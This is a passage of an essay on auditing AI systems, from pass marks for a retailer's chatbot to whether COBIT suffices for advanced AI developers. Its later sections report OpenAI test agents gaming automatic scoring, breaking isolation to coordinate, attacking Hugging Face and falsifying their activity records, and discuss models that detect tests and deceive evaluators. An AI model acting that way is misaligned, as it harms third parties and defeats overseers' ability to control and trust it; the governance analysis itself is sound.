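For each control, the toolkit lists questions, assessment methods and the evidence an auditor should collect. The control families include bias and fairness, data privacy, interaction between people and AI, and secure design. The toolkit also relates the controls to six dimensions of explainability: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Because it maps to the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act, it could be a source of tests for a crosswalk like the one above.

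The assessment guide separates a control's design from its operating effectiveness. A design test checks whether the control would work if staff followed it, and an operating test checks whether they did so over a period of time. The retailer's weekly review of conversations could pass the design test but fail the operating test because the reviewer was on holiday for most of August.

Members of the Tokyo chapter's standards committee reviewed the toolkit in August 2025. They liked its wide coverage, its concrete lists of evidence and its organization by stage of the AI life cycle. But they found that it has so many audit items that choosing the relevant ones takes considerable time, and that some questions are too abstract to use without further work.

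Two of the committee's other criticisms matter more to the retailer. The toolkit assumes that an organisation develops and manages the whole AI system, so it may be hard to apply to a product that calls an outside AI service, as the retailer's chatbot does. An auditor could mark each item as the retailer's job, the supplier's job or shared. The auditor would then send questions about training data to the supplier and record any refusal to answer in the risk register, instead of marking the question "not applicable".

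The toolkit also has no clear criteria for passing or failing, and the committee says each organisation must define its own. This leaves out the hardest part of the audit, because two auditors could collect the same evidence about the chatbot and reach opposite conclusions.

### Setting a pass mark for one control

Take the weekly review of the chatbot's answers about refunds. An abstract audit question would be "Does the organisation monitor the AI system's outputs?" The retailer can truthfully answer yes if someone glances at a few conversations each month. The auditor needs a criterion that the review could fail, agreed with the chatbot's owner before anyone looks at the results. For a 13-week quarter, the review might pass if it meets all of these conditions:

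- a record exists for every week, completed within five working days;
- the reviewer finds at least nine of ten wrong answers that the auditor has planted in the sample;
- the chatbot's owner suspends refund answers within an hour of learning that more than 1 in 50 were wrong.

The planted answers are the most informative test, because without them a reviewer who approves everything produces the same records as one who reads carefully. The auditor must remove the planted answers before calculating the chatbot's real error rate. The auditor should also exclude conversations chosen for their low customer ratings, since they are likely to contain more errors than a random sample.

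The chatbot needs its own pass mark, because a review can be done well and still find that the chatbot performs badly. The board's limit, invented for this example, was 1 wrong answer in 200. Suppose 80 of the 200 conversations sampled at random each week contain one answer about refunds, for a total of 1,040 answers over the quarter. The limit then allows five errors in the sample. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, five errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 100 across all refund answers. If the board wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 200, the auditor can accept at most one error.

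The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the weekly rule for suspending the chatbot. With 80 answers, two errors are enough to exceed 1 in 50. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1 in 200 would have two or more errors by chance in about 6 percent of weeks, and at least once in more than half of all quarters. A chatbot with a true error rate of 3 percent would stay in service in about 30 percent of weeks. Combining four weeks of answers reduces both kinds of mistake but delays detection. A larger weekly sample avoids the delay but takes more staff time.

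Checks should be stricter where a wrong answer could do more harm. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, takes this approach in a 2026 framework for its examiners. The framework covers customer service and other uses of AI, and includes example risk tiers and guidance on testing and internal audit. The retailer could check a small sample of conversations about opening hours and a much larger sample of those about refunds. It should check every conversation in which a customer reports an injury, because the chatbot is not supposed to handle those.

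## Whether general IT governance is adequate for advanced AI risks

The retailer's pass marks guard against wrong refunds and angry customers. Advanced AI could cause much greater harm. A model might be able to help someone build a weapon or break into a network. It might also work towards something its developer never intended, and people might lose control of systems they rely on.

Whether COBIT is enough depends on the company using it. A deployer such as the retailer gives its model a narrow job and can switch it off. A developer of the most capable models decides what they will be able to do, and may run thousands of copies on its own computers before selling access to anyone.

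### The case for building on general governance

An organization that deploys an AI system has to decide who owns it, how much risk to accept, what the supplier must disclose and who responds when something goes wrong. COBIT 2019 has objectives for all of these decisions. A board that already uses COBIT can give AI to its existing risk committee, which has a budget and the authority to stop a project. Managers will find a separate AI ethics group easier to ignore, although it may know more about models.

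Specialised methods can be added to this structure. *Unlock Safe AI Acceleration With Clear Governance* (Sekar and Khurana, 2025), an ISACA article, uses the "three lines of defense" familiar from banking and audit. The teams that own the models manage the risks day to day, an AI risk desk challenges their assumptions and reports to the board, ideally every quarter, and internal audit tests whether the controls work. The article adds methods specific to AI, such as yearly attack exercises against critical systems and automated scans for undeclared AI tools. It is based on the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and does not mention COBIT, so it supports general governance more than it supports ISACA's own framework.

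Stanfield (2026), in *Designing an AI Governance Program*, argues for putting AI controls inside a company's existing internal controls. Stanfield's model has administrative controls such as policies and named owners, technical controls such as access limits and model monitoring, and operational controls such as human review and incident response. It links them to the NIST AI RMF and to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Building on existing controls lets auditors test the AI controls with methods they already know.

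In the same article, Stanfield reviews research on why organisations adopt governance structures. Much of it finds that they do so to look legitimate, while their daily work changes little. A well-known framework like COBIT seems especially likely to be adopted this way, because its name alone reassures customers and regulators.

### What ISACA's survey shows

ISACA's 2026 AI Pulse Poll of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology suggests that many organisations have not yet put basic AI governance in place. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90 percent believe that employees in their organisation use AI, but only 38 percent report a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 percent in 2025. Another 30 percent report a limited policy, and 25 percent report none.

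The answers about control are more worrying than those about policy:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How quickly could you halt an AI system after a security incident? | Within 60 minutes: 32%; longer: 7%; don't know: 56% |
| Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm? | Board or executives: 28%; chief information or technology officer: 18%; chief information security officer: 13%; don't know: 20% |
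| How do people oversee the AI's actions? | Approve most beforehand: 36%; review some afterwards: 26%; step in only after an alert: 11%; don't know: 20% |

These figures come from the preview that ISACA (2026) published in March. ISACA also reports that only 12 percent have a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. The retailer's timed drill for switching off its chatbot would put it in a small minority.

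The poll records what individuals believe about their employers, and someone who answered "don't know" may have a colleague who knows. ISACA's announcements also do not compare organisations that use COBIT with those that don't. The results therefore show a gap in governance, but not how much of it, if any, COBIT closes.

The respondents' worries are also mostly those of deployers. Misinformation came first, at 82 percent, followed by privacy violations, social engineering, loss of intellectual property and job displacement. ISACA's five listed risks do not include a model evading its developer's control.

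### Objections to general frameworks

The core message of PeopleCert's *ITIL AI Governance* (2025) is that "traditional IT governance is insufficient for AI", contrary to ISACA's marketing. PeopleCert owns ITIL, an IT service management framework that competes with COBIT for the same managers' time and training budgets, so its claim needs the same caution as ISACA's praise for COBIT.

PeopleCert's best argument is that AI systems can make decisions too quickly for people to approve each one. If a system processes thousands of loan applications an hour, people have to set limits in advance and let it work within them. Accountability also becomes harder to trace, because a bad decision may result from the training data, the choice of model or the way a team deployed it. PeopleCert also says that adding AI "extensions" to weak governance is unlikely to work, and that some organisations must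 fix their existing governance first.

PeopleCert's remedy is less radical than its diagnosis, because it tells organisations to adapt their existing governance. It builds its own method on evaluating, directing and monitoring, the three activities COBIT's governance domain is named after. COBIT users can also set limits in advance, as the retailer did for wrong refund answers. The ITIL paper's ten key risks include bias, a shortage of skills and loss of human oversight, but none concerns models with dangerous capabilities. PeopleCert therefore adds little to COBIT on advanced AI risks.

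ISACA's position is less settled than its marketing suggests. In its 2024 paper on the DTEF, ISACA writes that in many ways "AI is just another technology", and later that AI systems need "a specialized governance framework". Both statements can be true if a company keeps its usual board, budget and risk register but tests AI differently from other software. But the paper then recommends the DTEF, which is a general framework.

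#### Harm to outsiders

COBIT 2019 derives the enterprise's goals from stakeholders' needs, and the DTEF has organisations keep risk within tolerance levels set by their executives. This works reasonably well when a company bears the consequences of its own mistakes. A retailer loses sales if its chatbot insults customers, but if a developer's model helps a stranger attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the developer, and its shareholders can lose no more than their investment.

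Under COBIT, stakeholders can include the public and a board can set strict limits on harm to outsiders, but the decision is left to the people who gain most from releasing the model.

The scoring in the COBIT 2019 spreadsheet makes the problem worse because it multiplies impact by likelihood. A catastrophe that managers consider very unlikely gets 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. The product, 5, is below the baseline company's score of 9, so it lowers the priority of the objectives that would control the catastrophe. COBIT 7's AI risk scenarios may add such a harm to the list, but they will not raise its priority if the new version still multiplies the two ratings.

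Sekar and Khurana use a similar calculation with a third factor for how hard a failure is to detect. On their scale, even an undetectable catastrophe would score only 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 if its likelihood were rated 1, below the 125 of a failure rated 5 on every factor. They recognise that scores don't capture chain reactions, and also recommend workshops on "what if" scenarios. A developer should probably go further by taking the most severe harms out of the ranking and setting a fixed limit for each.

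#### Processes and model behaviour

A developer could reach COBIT's capability level 5 for managed risk and still train a model that deceives its testers, because the level rates the process rather than the model. COBIT's supporters can fairly reply that testing is also a process, and that someone has to be responsible for it. That reply is good enough for the retailer, because an employee can check each refund answer against the written policy.

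Developers have no such answer key for a model's intentions. A model may behave well in a test because it has detected the test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Even a well-run process will produce unreliable results if it relies on an unreliable test. Neither COBIT nor ISACA's audit toolkit, which has no pass criteria, explains how to check whether a test of a model's intentions is reliable.

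#### Thresholds and stopping

COBIT 2019 contains no capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A board can write its own, and the retailer's board did something similar for refund errors. But the retailer loses only a few hours of convenience when it suspends its chatbot, while a developer that pauses training may fall months behind a competitor. Thresholds give outsiders little protection if the same executives can revise them under that pressure.

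In 2024, ISACA called halting AI "unrealistic" given its benefits. That was fair for office software, but developers of advanced models do sometimes slow down. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve safety. A governance framework for such companies needs to specify what should trigger a slowdown and who can end it.

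These objections matter little for the retailer's chatbot, which is so limited that COBIT is probably adequate if the tests are good. That changes if the retailer buys an agent that can write code, change prices or log in to suppliers' systems, because it then needs evidence from the developer about what the model can do and how it behaves unsupervised. COBIT's objective on vendors, APO10, gives the retailer a reason to ask for that evidence, but the retailer will need outside help to judge it.

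### Rules written for developers of advanced models

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) includes measures that COBIT lacks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who do must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also define risk tiers by what a model can do, decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, and withhold the model or add safeguards if it fails that standard. The code overlaps with COBIT in requiring developers to assign responsibility for these risks within the company.

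Anthropic's August 2026 report is an example of a specialised assessment. Anthropic has thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop new biological and chemical weapons. In the report's section on misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, Anthropic defends eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. None of COBIT 2019's 40 objectives requires a company to argue for such claims.

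The specialised assessment has serious weaknesses of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced models. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

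This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but an IT auditor would hesitate to call a review independent when the company under review can suppress it. A developer could learn here from ISACA's profession, which has long experience of keeping auditors separate from the work they check.

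Thresholds can also be hard to apply. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low, but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A written threshold gives reviewers something definite to dispute, which COBIT does not, but they can still disagree about when a model has reached it.

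Cotra thinks the current talk of "auditing" developers is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. If that is right, a developer cannot fill the gap in COBIT by adopting a better framework, because the necessary measurements do not exist yet.

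### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack.

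Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, which OpenAI had not intended. They began looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and this led to the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

COBIT 2019 has relevant objectives for every part of this. The matches below are unofficial and rest on each objective's general purpose.

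| What happened | COBIT 2019 objective | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Agents received impossible tasks | BAI03, managed solutions identification and build | How to find tasks that reward cheating |
| Isolated agents found a way to communicate | DSS05, managed security services | How strong the barriers must be against the model under test |
| Hundreds of agents attacked another company | EDM03, ensured risk optimisation | How much risk to outsiders a test may create, and what should end it |
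| Agents falsified parts of their own activity records | MEA01, managed performance and conformance monitoring | How to monitor a system that can alter the evidence |
| The agents' aims were unclear at first | DSS03, managed problems | How to trace behaviour back to training |

Ordinary IT governance might have helped with the first two. A quality check could have caught some of the impossible tasks, and a security review could have found that the software store did not keep its users apart. COBIT gives a company good reasons to do both. But, as with the retailer's crosswalk, COBIT's objectives are broad enough to fit almost anything, so the fact that they cover these checks does not show that a company using COBIT would have prevented the attack.

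Any governance that depends on periodic reports would have had a timing problem, because less than three days passed between the first message on the agents' main message board and the attack. The retailer's weekly review of conversations could have come after the whole episode was over, and a quarterly report to the board of directors would have. A developer needs tests to stop automatically and at once under set conditions, such as any contact between agents that should be isolated.

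The DTEF's Emergence domain comes closest to describing the problem, but these agents crossed a boundary they had recognised, so a developer has to back its written limits with technical ones.

The records also caused difficulties. METR found successful falsification, all of it small-scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, but still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. An auditor trained on COBIT would know to ask for complete and trustworthy logs, but reading them takes a different skill and is currently expensive.

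The search for the incident's cause shows why specialised knowledge matters. The Decoder, reporting OpenAI's early account, wrote that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. A company that acted on the early explanation might have secured the answers but kept the impossible tasks that led to the break-in.

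METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes, so its report cannot establish which management decisions contributed to the incident. The problem was not limited to OpenAI. METR had already run a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* documented dozens of other incidents, according to The Decoder. Developers like these can use COBIT to assign responsibility and help make sure that routine checks happen, but it is not adequate without capability thresholds, tests of model behaviour and technical limits on what the models can access.

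### Evidence on outcomes

The argument so far has relied on reasoning and one well-documented incident because ISACA has published little evidence of how well its frameworks work. Its white papers on COBIT and the DTEF use hypothetical companies, and its poll does not separate users of the frameworks from other respondents. Stanfield's article proposes a model and presents its table of controls as a basis for future empirical work. None of these sources measures whether a company that applies COBIT or the DTEF to AI has fewer or less harmful failures.

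A useful study would follow companies that deploy similar AI systems, only some of which use COBIT to govern them. Researchers could plant errors and count how many each company finds, or call a surprise drill and time how long each takes to switch its system off. Such a study would provide little evidence about developers of advanced models, because there are only a few of them and the failures that matter most are too rare, and potentially too severe, to wait for and count.
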